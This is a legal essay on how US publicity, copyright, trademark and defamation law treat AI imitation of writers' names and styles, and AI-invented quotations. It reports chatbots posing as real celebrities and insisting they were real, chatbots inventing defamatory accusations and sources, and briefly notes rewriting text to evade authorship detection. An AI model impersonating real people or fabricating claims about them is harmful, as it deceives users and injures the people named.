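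Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, held that the actors could sue under sections 50 and 51, for breach of contract, and under state consumer protection law. He had to assume their allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Lovo was liable. Lovo had openly advertised its voices as clones, but that did not defeat the New York claims.

The case also shows how much a writer's claim depends on the use of her name. New York's statute lists voice, so Lehrman could sue Lovo even though the company called him "Kyle Snow". The statute does not list writing style, so Angwin would have had a much weaker claim if Grammarly had presented the same suggestions, drawn from her work, as the advice of a fictional editor.

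Federal judges in California have applied section 3344 to AI-made images. In *Young v. NeoCortext* (2023), Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued the maker of Reface, an app that puts a user's face on pictures of celebrities. He objected that the app offered pictures of him and used watermarked free samples to sell subscriptions. The company argued that copyright law overrode his claim and that the swapped pictures were transformative. The judge refused to dismiss the case because he could not decide at that stage that the pictures were transformative. The argument that the use was transformative would be weaker for Grammarly, which displayed Angwin's name and career unchanged.

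People who aren't famous have also brought right-of-publicity claims. In 2026 Spokeo, which sells personal information, agreed to a preliminary $10 million settlement with plaintiffs from nine states who objected to its use of their details in teaser profiles to sell subscriptions, according to Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row*.

### False endorsement under federal law

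Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law, allows claims for false endorsement nationwide. The plaintiff must show that her name, or another sign of her identity, works like a trademark, and that the defendant's use of it is likely to confuse consumers about whether she sponsors or approves of the product. In 1985 Woody Allen won a case under this section over an advertisement that featured a lookalike.

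Oetken dismissed the Lovo actors' claims under section 43(a). He accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark, and that a plaintiff need not be a celebrity if consumers recognise her to some extent. But Lehrman and Sage sold their voices as a service, and had not shown that their voices mainly identified who was behind a product. He relied on an earlier case about a calendar with photographs of Babe Ruth, where the pictures showed the calendar's contents and did not suggest that Ruth had endorsed it. He also worried that a broader rule would let actors sue newcomers who happened to sound like them.

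A writer's name is a better trademark than a voice actor's voice, since readers rely on a byline to tell whose column they are reading. Petrie would have more trouble proving confusion, because although "Advice from Joan Petrie" suggests that she approves of the app, each comment has a disclaimer under it that she has no part in it. She has a reasonable case if customers see the disclaimer only after paying, or in tiny print, but probably not if they see it beside her name every time.

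Grammarly's wording is somewhere in between. Brewer thought "inspired by" was a conventional way to signal that someone has not authorised a product, though he acknowledged that ordinary readers might not always understand it. The complaint alleges that Grammarly designed the tool so that customers would believe the experts had written the comments, or were at least associated with them. But Angwin did not bring a Lanham Act claim, and none of her publicity claims requires her to prove that anyone was confused.

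Lying about permission isn't necessarily false advertising under the Lanham Act either. Lovo allegedly told customers that its clones came with all commercial rights. Judge Oetken held that this was a statement about licensing, and that false advertising covers only false statements about the nature, qualities or geographic origin of what a company sells.

### When the name appears only in the prompt

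Grammarly chose to display Angwin's name. It is much less clear who is responsible when a user types a writer's name into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for an essay in her style.

In August 2026 the singer Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno, which generates songs from written prompts, in federal court in Massachusetts. According to their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), typing only "Guy Forsyth", the name of one plaintiff, produced a blues-rock song titled "Guy Forsyth". Typing "buddy guy" produced "Stone Blues in My Shoes", with vocals that allegedly resemble Buddy Guy's. The musicians are suing under New York's section 51, California common law and the publicity laws of many other states. They argue that Suno itself uses their names, because it built a system in which a name works as a "retrieval key" for a musician's identity. Suno says that it does not use artists'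 names as a category of training data and that its filters block them in prompts. The musicians call the filters a pretext.

The musicians also disclaim any right to a style or genre, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. This keeps their claim within traditional publicity law but makes it harder to win, because they must show that responding to a typed name is itself a commercial use of that name. A court might hesitate to accept this, since search engines also make money by responding to names. The claim is stronger for songs titled with the musician's name, because Suno displays the name.

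The allegation most likely to succeed is that Suno encouraged paid marketing partners to advertise what its software could do with musicians' names. Publicity law has always prohibited naming someone in an advertisement without permission. A chatbot company would likewise take a serious risk if it advertised "Write like Joan Petrie". If a user types her name on his own initiative, her claim against the company is weak. A user who only wanted to read the result hasn't used her name for trade either.

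### Chatbots that pose as real people

Some companies host chatbots that answer in the first person as a named individual. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's platforms hosted flirtatious bots that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without their permission. Users had created many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three. Some carried a "parody" label. During Reuters' tests, the bots often insisted they were the real celebrities. Meta deleted about a dozen bots shortly before the story appeared.

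A chatbot like this can turn a labelled imitation into falsely signed text in the middle of a conversation. For a publicity claim, that matters less than whether the company used the name for advertising or trade. A bot that the company made and promoted resembles Expert Review. When a user makes the bot, the company can argue that the user chose the name, although the company still earns money from the conversations. The parody defence is weak if the bot only simulates spending time with the celebrity and doesn't comment on her. Few courts have ruled on these chatbots.

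People can also make chatbots of private individuals without their knowledge. In October 2024 Drew Crecente discovered a bot on Character.AI that used the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in Texas in 2006 at 18. The company removed it after he complained. He might have struggled to bring a publicity claim, because Texas protects a dead person's name only if it has commercial value.

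### After a writer's death

The rights of the dead vary more between states than those of the living. New York's section 50 protects only living people, and California's common-law right also ends at death, as a court ruled in 1979 in a case brought by the heirs of the actor Bela Lugosi. Both states have since passed separate statutes for the dead. California's protects a dead person's name for 70 years if it had commercial value. New York's section 50-f lasts 40 years but covers only people who died after it took effect in May 2021. Texas protects names for 50 years and Indiana for 100. In Tennessee the right lasts ten years, and then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially.

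Courts usually apply the law of the state where the person lived at death. Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles, but her estate had told the tax authorities that she was a New York resident. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the western states held the estate to that statement. New York gave no right of publicity to people who had died in 1962, so the estate had none to enforce.

Expert Review also used the names of dead writers, who could not opt out. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who lived in Ithaca, New York, died in 1996, so his heirs probably have no claim under New York law. The feminist author bell hooks died in December 2021 in Kentucky, which protects the names of public figures for 50 years after death. Her heirs may have a claim, but Angwin's complaint relies only on the laws of New York and California.

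## Imitating a writing style without using the name

The publisher of the anonymous essay on rent control imitated Joan Petrie's columns but never used her name. Petrie's claim against the advice app works because the app displays her name. She would have to persuade a court that the law protects the way she writes to win against the essay's publisher. Copyright law does not protect writing style, and her most helpful precedents are right-of-publicity cases about two singers and a game show hostess.

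### Expression and style in copyright law

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Copyright protects how an author expresses an idea, which for a columnist means the words and their arrangement. A writing style is closer to a method, because an author can use it to write new sentences on any subject.

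Suppose Petrie opened a column with "The mayor calls the rent freeze temporary. So is February, and nobody looks forward to that." A stranger who writes "The council calls the new fee modest. So is a mosquito" has copied her manner. Like her, he repeats an official's adjective and then undercuts it with a comparison, but the sentences are his own, so he doesn't infringe her copyright. If he writes "The mayor calls the rent freeze temporary. So is February, and no one looks forward to that either", he has copied her sentences and changed a word or two. One copied joke may be too little to sue over, but a whole column of them would probably infringe her copyright.

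The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites two decisions on prose. In *Douglas v. Osteen* (2009), a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act does not protect a particular writing style. In *Whitehead v. CBS/Viacom* (2004), a judge accepted that similar styles can add to the overall resemblance between two works, but not that style alone is protected. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that some of what people call style is sometimes copyrightable, because a combination of choices can be protectable even if no single choice is. That might help Petrie if the essay closely tracked one of her columns, but much less if the model took a little from each of several. Pamela Samuelson, another copyright scholar, told the Office that a style people can identify only by looking at several works together is far too abstract to protect.

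A model asked to imitate a writer may also copy her sentences. When Gupta and Ishihara had six models imitate Amazon reviewers, Google's Gemini 3 Pro seemed much the best at it, but it was also reusing the reviewers' sentences. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with the samples, whereas the reviewers repeated only 58 sentences from one set of their reviews to another. With a second prompt that firmly prohibited copying, the number of matches fell only to 690. Many of the matches were stock phrases that nobody owns. But in one case the model kept a reviewer's sarcastic aside about a purchase and changed little except the name of the product. Before Petrie pays a lawyer to argue about style, she should compare the essay with her columns line by line.

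Another copyright argument concerns the copying done to train a model. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) accepts that copyright does not protect style, but argues that fine-tuning a model on one author's collected works to imitate that author should not count as fair use, the exception that permits some copying without permission. Courts deciding on fair use consider whether the copying harms the market for the original, and an imitation can compete with the author's own books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted that a flood of machine-written books could cause this kind of harm. If courts adopt the argument, authors could stop some imitations without owning their styles. The argument would do little for Petrie, because pasting a few columns into a prompt involves much less copying.

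### Two singers and a robot

Publicity law is more promising because some courts have used it to protect people whose names never appeared. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a television commercial, but her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Ford had a licence to use the song, and the commercial did not use Midler's name or picture.

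In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that California's section 3344 did not help Bette Midler, since the voice used was that of her imitator, Ula Hedwig, and "likeness" means a visual image. But the court allowed a claim under California common law, limited to cases where someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Midler won $400,000, and the Supreme Court let the judgment stand in 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992) described the result as a ban on imitating a well-known singer's distinctive "style", which is broader than what the court held.

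The difference between voice and style mattered in the Ninth Circuit's *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992). Frito-Lay wanted a Doritos radio commercial that resembled "Step Right Up", a song in which Tom Waits makes fun of salesmen. Waits publicly refused to do commercials. Frito-Lay's advertising agency hired Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits's gravelly voice. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages for the misappropriation of his voice.

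The defendants admitted that they copied Waits's style but denied imitating his voice. Waits's lawyer agreed that the law did not protect style. The trial judge told the jurors that, for Waits to win, people who knew his voice had to have believed he was singing, and that "it is not enough that they were reminded of plaintiff". The appeals court approved these instructions.

The Ninth Circuit case *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1992) involved no human imitator. Vanna White, the hostess of *Wheel of Fortune*, sued Samsung over an advertisement for video recorders that showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery turning letters on the programme's set. The judges agreed that the robot was not her "likeness" under section 3344, but the majority allowed her common-law claim to go ahead because it did not matter how Samsung had evoked her identity. They wrote that a rule prohibiting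 only nine methods "merely challenges the clever advertising strategist to come up with the tenth". A jury awarded her $403,000 in 1994, according to the University of Oregon's *J385*, a course page on communication law.

Judge Arthur Alarcon dissented because he could find no California decision that allowed such a claim without the use of a name or likeness. When the court declined to rehear the case, another judge objected that every famous person now had an exclusive right to anything that reminded viewers of her. A right that broad is also the main danger in extending *White* to prose, since much writing reminds readers of other writing.

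### From a singing voice to prose

The rent-control essay is a poor test of these cases, because all three were about advertisements. The Midler court said that using someone's identity for an "informative or cultural" purpose is immune, and an opinion on rent control has that kind of purpose. Suppose instead that a furniture chain runs a full-page advertisement about the misery of moving apartments in Petrie's own newspaper, opposite her usual column. A model wrote it from samples of her work, and it has no byline. Regular readers assume that she was paid to write it.

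The reasoning in *White* helps her at first. If the method of evoking someone does not matter, prose can evoke a person as well as a robot can. The chain also deliberately used a model to imitate her manner, just as the agency hired Hedwig to imitate Midler's voice.

Under the instruction in *Waits*, Petrie would then need readers who believed that she wrote the advertisement, not just that it sounded like her. The readers who wrote to ask whether the rent-control essay was hers would be weak witnesses, because they were unsure. The furniture advertisement gives her a stronger case because of where it appears. In *White*, too, the advertisement identified White largely through its setting, since many women wear blond wigs and long gowns but only White turned letters on that set. If the chain ran the furniture advertisement in another city, readers there would not think of Petrie.

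The main obstacle is that a writer's "voice" is what the *Waits* court called style. The *Midler* court compared a voice to a face, and friends can recognise each other from a few words on the phone. A writing style consists of choices about wording and rhythm, much like a singer's phrasing, and another writer can learn it. A few courts have given style more protection. The Copyright Office cites two cases, neither of which concerned writing. In *Henley v. Dillard Department Stores* (1999), a federal court in Texas recognised "performing style" as part of a person's protected persona. In *Keller v. Electronic Arts* (2013), the Ninth Circuit treated an athlete's style of play as part of his likeness.

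Federal copyright law may also block the claim, because the Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Midler's claim avoided this problem because the sounds of a voice are not "fixed" as a written work is, and because her voice was "more personal than any work of authorship". Petrie's sentences are fixed as soon as she writes them, and her style exists only in works of authorship. A defendant would argue that she is asking a state court for protection that section 102(b) denies. A federal judge in Michigan accepted a similar argument in *Romantics v. Activision* (2008), holding that the Act overrode a band's claim to its "distinctive sound" because the sound was that of a copyrighted song.

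Petrie can answer that her complaint is about readers who wrongly think she endorsed a sofa. Copyright infringement doesn't require proof that anyone was misled, so her claim should survive if she can prove that people were. But that makes it very close to a false endorsement claim, and leaves her with no separate right in her style.

In *Burck v. Mars* (2008), a federal judge in New York held that the state's publicity statute should be "strictly construed" and does not cover an individual's personality or style of performance, so it would be hard to argue that it covers a columnist's dry manner. She would have a better chance under California common law, but that probably does not apply to a New York writer suing over a New York newspaper.

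No court appears to have ruled on a right-of-publicity claim based on prose style alone. The Copyright Office suggests the law here may be undeveloped because easy, near-perfect imitation is so new. *Waits* came closest of the three cases, because the trial judge let the jury consider Waits's songwriting style, though only for his separate false endorsement claim. A claim over prose style would probably fail almost everywhere. It would be most likely to succeed in a state with broad common-law protection, against an advertisement that deceives readers who know the writer's work well.

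### Midjourney's list of artists

Visual artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz took a similar argument further in January 2023, when they sued three companies, including Stability AI and Midjourney, whose software generates images from written prompts. Judge William Orrick dismissed their right-of-publicity claims that autumn, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023). IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reported that the artists replaced them with Lanham Act claims.

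The artists' claims against Midjourney concern how it promoted imitating them. Their complaint, as quoted by the Center for Art Law, alleges that Midjourney's tips for users included "try invoking unique artists to get a unique style". The tips listed Greg Rutkowski, who is now also a plaintiff, and Midjourney removed the advice two weeks after the lawsuit began. The artists allege that the company's list of names, together with a showcase of images, falsely implied that they endorsed the product. They also make a claim over trade dress, the overall look by which buyers recognize whose product they are seeing, and describe Midjourney's model as a trade dress database.

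In August 2024 Orrick allowed both claims to go ahead. As The Fashion Law's *Snapshot* explains, he left for a later stage the question of whether a reasonably careful consumer would have taken the list to mean that the artists endorsed Midjourney. Because the artists' names were important to both claims, the ruling is a warning to any company that advertises "write like" a list of columnists, but it gives little guidance on the rent-control essay, whose publisher named nobody.

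The trade dress claim comes closer to protecting style itself, though it is harder to apply to text. Readers might recognise a newspaper column by its typeface, layout and photograph, but a model that imitates the prose reproduces none of those.

Orrick has not yet ruled on whether anyone was confused. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that tracks copyright lawsuits against AI companies, reported in February 2026 that the hearing on whether the case can be decided without a trial had moved from November 2026 to 17 February 2027.

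### How close the imitations get

Petrie could win only if readers took an imitation for her own work, so it matters how good imitations are. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 Amazon reviewers, out of 2,144, whose writing was most consistent. For each imitation, they gave a model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. Each of the six models wrote 400 imitations. Software measured how much each one differed from the real person's writing. An imitation counted as successful if the difference was smaller than the cutoff that best separates reviews by the same person from reviews by different people.

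Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, while DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT 5.2 never did. The researchers chose these six models in January 2026, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so the figures probably understate what a prompt can do today.

The researchers also found that, for five of the six models, imitations were closer when the reviewer's own writing was more consistent. How much the reviewer's style stood out from other people's made no reliable difference. A legal claim modelled on *Midler* requires a distinctive voice, so a writer with a plain, consistent style may be among the easiest to imitate and among the least likely to win.

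The results of *Catch Me If You Can?* seem much more alarming at first. For each of 400 ordinary writers, models received five writing samples and a summary of another text by the same person, then wrote their own version of that text. Software judged whether the imitation and the real text were by the same author. The figures below are for GPT-4o, which also wrote from the summary alone for comparison.

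| Kind of writing | Software's accuracy on real texts | Imitations accepted, with five samples | Imitations accepted, with no samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 89% | 95% | 93% |
| Work emails | 89% | 96% | 85% |
| Online forum posts | 88% | 64% | 57% |
| Blog posts | 91% | 19% | 8% |

The 96% score for emails overstates how well the model imitated the person's style, since a model that had never seen the person's emails scored 85%. The software was probably responding largely to subject matter and format, which the summary supplied. In blogs, where people's styles vary most, the samples helped but the imitations still usually failed. These results are reassuring for Petrie but worrying for payroll offices, because a work email gives a reader very little style to check.

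### Whether readers can tell

The legal question is what people believed, and a software test can't settle that. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading graduate writing programmes, to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared passages in pairs, one by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. When judging style, they could also see a genuine passage by the author being imitated.

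When the models were given only a prompt, the trained writers strongly preferred the imitations written by people, while general readers showed no preference on style. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on an author's books, the trained writers chose its passage as the better match for the author's style about 74% of the time, and general readers chose it about 80% of the time. Fine-tuning the model and generating enough raw text to fill a novel typically cost $81 per author.

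These results do not show that readers would mistake the machine's work for Atwood's. Readers chose the better of two imitations, one by a machine and one by a human. Nobody asked them whether Atwood had written either one, which is roughly what the jury in *Waits* had to consider. Gupta and Ishihara cite two other studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which readers failed to detect imitations of individual authors. Still, Carter spent ten years learning to imitate Waits's voice, and for $81 someone can now use AI to imitate an author's style better than most trained writers can.

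### What software can prove about authorship

If Petrie did sue, both sides might hire experts with software. On genuine texts, the programs in *Catch Me If You Can?* correctly judged whether two texts had the same author about 90% of the time. When they chose from 50 to 150 people, the right author was among their first five choices 80% to 96% of the time. Simpler software that counts features of style put the right author first in 34% to 46% of cases. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, report high accuracy for a language model that uses such counts to identify who wrote news articles. They also used the model's reasoning to guide a rewrite of the text, which made its author harder to identify.

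An error rate of one in ten is too high for authorship software to settle a lawsuit alone, and deliberate imitation can make it less reliable. Gupta and Ishihara describe a 2025 study in which attacks with open models fooled such software up to 78% of the time, and a 2026 study in which GPT-4o failed to fool it with simple prompts. Even a reliable match would prove only that the essay resembles Petrie's work, which its publisher would readily admit.

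Software is more useful to Petrie for showing that she did not write something. Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to distinguish reviews by humans and six models, and it recognised the human reviews more than 95% of the time. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted imitations as machine-written and none of the human ones, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. A detector would therefore probably support Petrie's denial if the rent-control publisher used a prompt, but probably not if he fine-tuned a model on twenty years of her columns.

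### Whether the law should protect style

Writers' groups think the law's lack of protection for style made sense only when imitation was hard work. The Authors Guild, which represents professional writers in the United States, told the Copyright Office that authors spend years developing a voice and now find imitations of their work on sale. It pointed out that somebody had already used AI to write the last two novels in George R. R. Martin's unfinished *A Song of Ice and Fire* series. An anonymous artist told the Office that in November 2023 the top Google result for Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of McKernan's style. A model can produce far more imitations than a person can, enough to make the original hard to find.

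Adobe proposed the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right Act, or FAIR Act. As the Copyright Office describes it, artists could sue anyone who used AI tools to intentionally imitate their unique personal style or likeness for commercial gain. The intent requirement would protect a newcomer who happens to write like Petrie. Intent would often be easy to prove, because a prompt asking for her style is fairly plain evidence. Petrie could probably use the act against the furniture chain. She could use it against the rent-control publisher only if a court decided that he sought commercial gain, perhaps because his website carries advertisements.

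Opponents of protecting style worry mainly that it has no clear boundaries. The Copyright Office observed that an artist's style is usually hard to define apart from a particular work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, warned that restricting something as elusive as style would undermine the cultural progress that copyright exists to encourage. Google, which has an interest in the outcome, made a similar argument about artists taking inspiration from one another.

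Adobe's proposal solves only part of this problem. A jury might find it easy to decide that a company tried to imitate Petrie, but it would still have to decide which features of her writing are uniquely hers, since many columnists write dryly about mayors. The proposal would also treat the same newsletter differently depending on whether a model or a freelancer wrote it. Supporters can reasonably reply that this difference is intended, because a freelancer needs a week to write what a model can produce in a few seconds.

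The Copyright Office took the writers' complaints seriously but recommended leaving style out of the federal law it wants against realistic fakes of people's voices and appearance. It thought other laws, including the Lanham Act's ban on passing off, might be enough. The FTC had told it that mimicking a creator's writing style may be an unfair or deceptive practice, especially when a copyright violation deceives consumers or exploits the creator's reputation. These remedies mostly require someone to be misled, so they generally don't help a novelist whose readers buy a cheap imitation labelled as AI.

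That novelist's case is the strongest reason to change the law, but nobody knows how common it will be. Judge Chhabria thought that famous authors with loyal readers would lose few sales to AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results suggest otherwise, because readers liked imitations of such authors. They propose that developers block non-parodic imitations of individual authors, though they admit that users can get around the blocks by rewording their requests. They also suggest making fair use depend on a prominent notice that AI wrote the text. But all of their comparisons were blind, so they could not tell whether readers would still prefer the AI version after seeing the notice, or whether a low enough price would make them stop caring that AI wrote it. The Office said it might reconsider its position if existing protections prove inadequate, and evidence on those two questions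 would help it decide.

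## Invented quotations and false claims of authorship

A trade magazine published an invented quotation of Joan Petrie calling a city official corrupt. Her best claim against it is defamation, the civil wrong of publishing a false statement that injures someone's reputation. It makes no difference whether a reporter or a chatbot made up the quotation. Forgery law and publicity law are unlikely to help her. If the invented words did her no harm, defamation would be much less useful and American law would offer her very little, while England and Germany give people some control over words falsely attributed to them.

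### How a quotation can injure the person quoted

To win a claim for libel, or written defamation, a plaintiff must show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about her to someone else, and was at fault. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court described two ways a fabricated quotation can damage the speaker's reputation. It may contain a false fact, as when an official appears to admit to a criminal conviction he doesn't have. It may also make the speaker look bad for having said it. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had made up the quotation, Lennon might have had a claim whether or not the Beatles really were more popular.

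In a 1985 case that the justices cited, a California court let the actor Tom Selleck's father sue a tabloid over an interview he said he never gave. Readers could have concluded that he was willing to discuss his son's private life with the tabloids.

Petrie would argue that the quotation makes her look like a columnist who accuses people without evidence. The magazine would reply that columnists call officials corrupt all the time and nobody thinks less of them. The official has a more obvious claim against the magazine than Petrie does, because a publisher that repeats a defamatory accusation is generally as liable as the person who first made it. He has no claim against Petrie, because she never made the accusation.

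### When an altered quotation is false enough

Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after he turned against Freud's theories. Janet Malcolm interviewed him for The New Yorker, recorded more than 40 hours of tape, and in 1983 published a long profile consisting largely of quotations attributed to him. He sued over quotations that were not on the tapes. In one, he describes himself as an "intellectual gigolo" whom people enjoy but don't take out in public. On tape he had said that senior analysts considered him "a private asset but a public liability". Malcolm maintained that she had not recorded all of their conversations.

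Masson wanted the Court to treat any change beyond grammar and syntax as false. The Court refused, because reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and even those with tapes have to edit it. It held that an altered quotation is false only if the change materially alters the meaning. But it rejected the lower court's rule, which had protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said, because readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's words rather than the writer's interpretation.

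Masson had said he took the middle name Moussaieff because he "just liked it", and Malcolm quoted him as saying "it sounded better". The justices thought the difference was trivial, but found that the other five passages differed enough for a jury to consider.

Under this test, if a reporter has a model smooth out a rambling interview without changing its meaning, the person quoted has no libel claim over the new wording. Petrie would also lose if she had told another reporter that the official sold his votes to developers, because "corrupt" adds nothing to that accusation.

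### Careless and reckless authors

A public figure has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Recklessness requires that the defendant actually had serious doubts, so carelessness is not enough. A columnist with twenty years of bylines is probably a public figure. Private individuals can usually win by proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, but since 2020 New York has applied the tougher standard to anyone who sues over a public statement on a matter of public interest.

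Masson's case shows how difficult it is to win a claim over false quotations. According to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but also found that Malcolm had not been reckless.

The author of the magazine article is in a weaker position than Malcolm because he never spoke to Petrie, so he had reason to wonder where a new quotation from her came from. If he also knew that chatbots invent quotations, a jury might infer that he had serious doubts and chose not to check. He would answer that he assumed the model had found the remark in one of her columns. If the jury believed him, he was merely careless, and Petrie would lose.

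Many authors are just careless. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes finding 26 faulty quotations in his own book after five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. That much editing suggests he believed the quotations were real, but it does not show that anyone checked them against their sources. A private person he misquoted might therefore still be able to prove negligence.

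Fault is easiest to prove when the text is falsely signed. Someone who emails Petrie's editor a confession of plagiarism in her name knows that she never confessed. But if she had plagiarised, she would probably lose a libel claim, because truth is a defence to libel, although it was not a defence to the criminal charges in *People v. Golb*.

### False light

Many states also recognise a claim called false light, for publicity that gives people a false impression of someone. The impression must be highly offensive to a reasonable person and must reach the public at large, and the defendant usually must have known it was false or been reckless about whether it was. The plaintiff doesn't have to show damage to her reputation.

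The Supreme Court upheld a false light claim in *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974). A newspaper feature described the expression on a widow's face and implied that she had refused to talk to the reporter about the bridge collapse that killed her husband. She had not been at home when the reporter visited. The feature might have made readers feel sorry for her, but it gave them no reason to think badly of her.

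Petrie can't use this claim, because New York doesn't recognise it. New York plaintiffs have to rely on the state's publicity statute, which courts have sometimes applied to invented speech. In 1967 the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn won a case against the publisher of a children's biography of him that was full of imaginary dialogue. But in *Messenger v. Gruner + Jahr* (2000), New York's highest court ruled against a teenage model whose photographs a magazine had printed beside an anonymous girl's letter about getting drunk and having sex. The magazine had set quotations from the letter next to the pictures, so readers could easily have thought the model wrote it. The court decided that the photographs illustrated a newsworthy column, and that Spahn's case covered only works that are essentially fiction. One fake quotation in a real news article is much closer to *Messenger* than to Spahn's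 case.

### Chatbots that state falsehoods

Most court cases about false statements by AI concern claims of fact, but they also suggest how judges might treat an invented quotation. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary included an accusation, absent from the real suit, that Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025 (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025).

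Walters lost on several grounds, according to Eric Goldman's blog. Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, knew from experience that it made things up, and did not believe the summary. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than other companies would have been, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

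Little of this would help the trade magazine. Its readers saw a quotation under a reporter's byline, with none of the chatbot's warnings, and had no reason to doubt it. The magazine could cite the judge's holding that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. But negligence depends on what others in the same profession would do, and most editors expect reporters to check where a quotation came from.

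A Delaware case is going better for the plaintiff. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots accused him of rape and other crimes and invented sources for the accusations. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss his suit in July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Google relied on its warnings to users, but she put off deciding their effect because she did not know what they said or who had seen them. She also noted that Delaware, unlike Georgia, does not require proof that anyone believed the statement.

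As a public figure, Starbuck must show that particular people at Google who were responsible for what it published knew the statements were false or were reckless about their truth. That would normally be impossible with a made-up quotation, since nobody at the company has read it. Starbuck says he sent Google's lawyers two written complaints before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. Adams thought the complaints could support an inference of recklessness if they reached people who could have fixed the problem and did nothing. A precise written complaint could therefore help anyone who discovers that a chatbot is inventing quotations from them.

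Some of Starbuck's evidence is much weaker. He alleges that a Google chatbot admitted that its makers had designed it to harm people whose politics they disliked and that it had given 2,843,917 users false statements about him. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to trust these admissions while accusing the chatbot of constantly making things up. Adams replied that at this stage the admissions only had to be possible. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes her calling the theory "sensational". A chatbot usually has no access to such information about itself, so these admissions may be no more reliable than its accusations against him.

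The closest American case to an invented quotation is James Keene's defamation suit against Google. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and his story inspired the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". He alleges that the Wikipedia article said no such thing. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reported that in a January 2026 brief, apparently in his case, Google argued that its disclaimers mean ordinary users would not take the summaries as fact. A federal judge let part of his suit go ahead in September. Google will find it harder to rely on its disclaimers when a summary names a source, because a citation, like quotation marks, gives readers a reason to believe the text.

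Other American disputes have resolved little. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, which settled and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI, according to the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026). A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, claims that Google's false summary about a lawsuit cost it $24.7 million in 2024, but the only ruling 報新聞 had found by mid-November was about which court should hear the case.

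A Munich court went further when Google's AI summaries linked two publishers to fraud by confusing them with other companies. It ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. ASIS International (2026) reported that the court rejected Google's argument that the content was not its own. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

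### A dull essay under someone else's name

Suppose a website about urban history publishes an accurate but rather dull essay on zoning under Petrie's byline. A model wrote the essay, and the site's owner added her name because it looked respectable. The site has no advertisements and sells nothing.

The essay doesn't make anyone think less of her, so it isn't defamatory. If it were full of mistakes, she might have a claim. In *Clevenger v. Baker, Voorhis & Co.* (1960), New York's highest court let a lawyer sue a publisher for libel after it kept his name on a new edition of a legal manual that he had not edited and that contained errors. But a model can now easily write competent text, which makes harm to her reputation harder to show.

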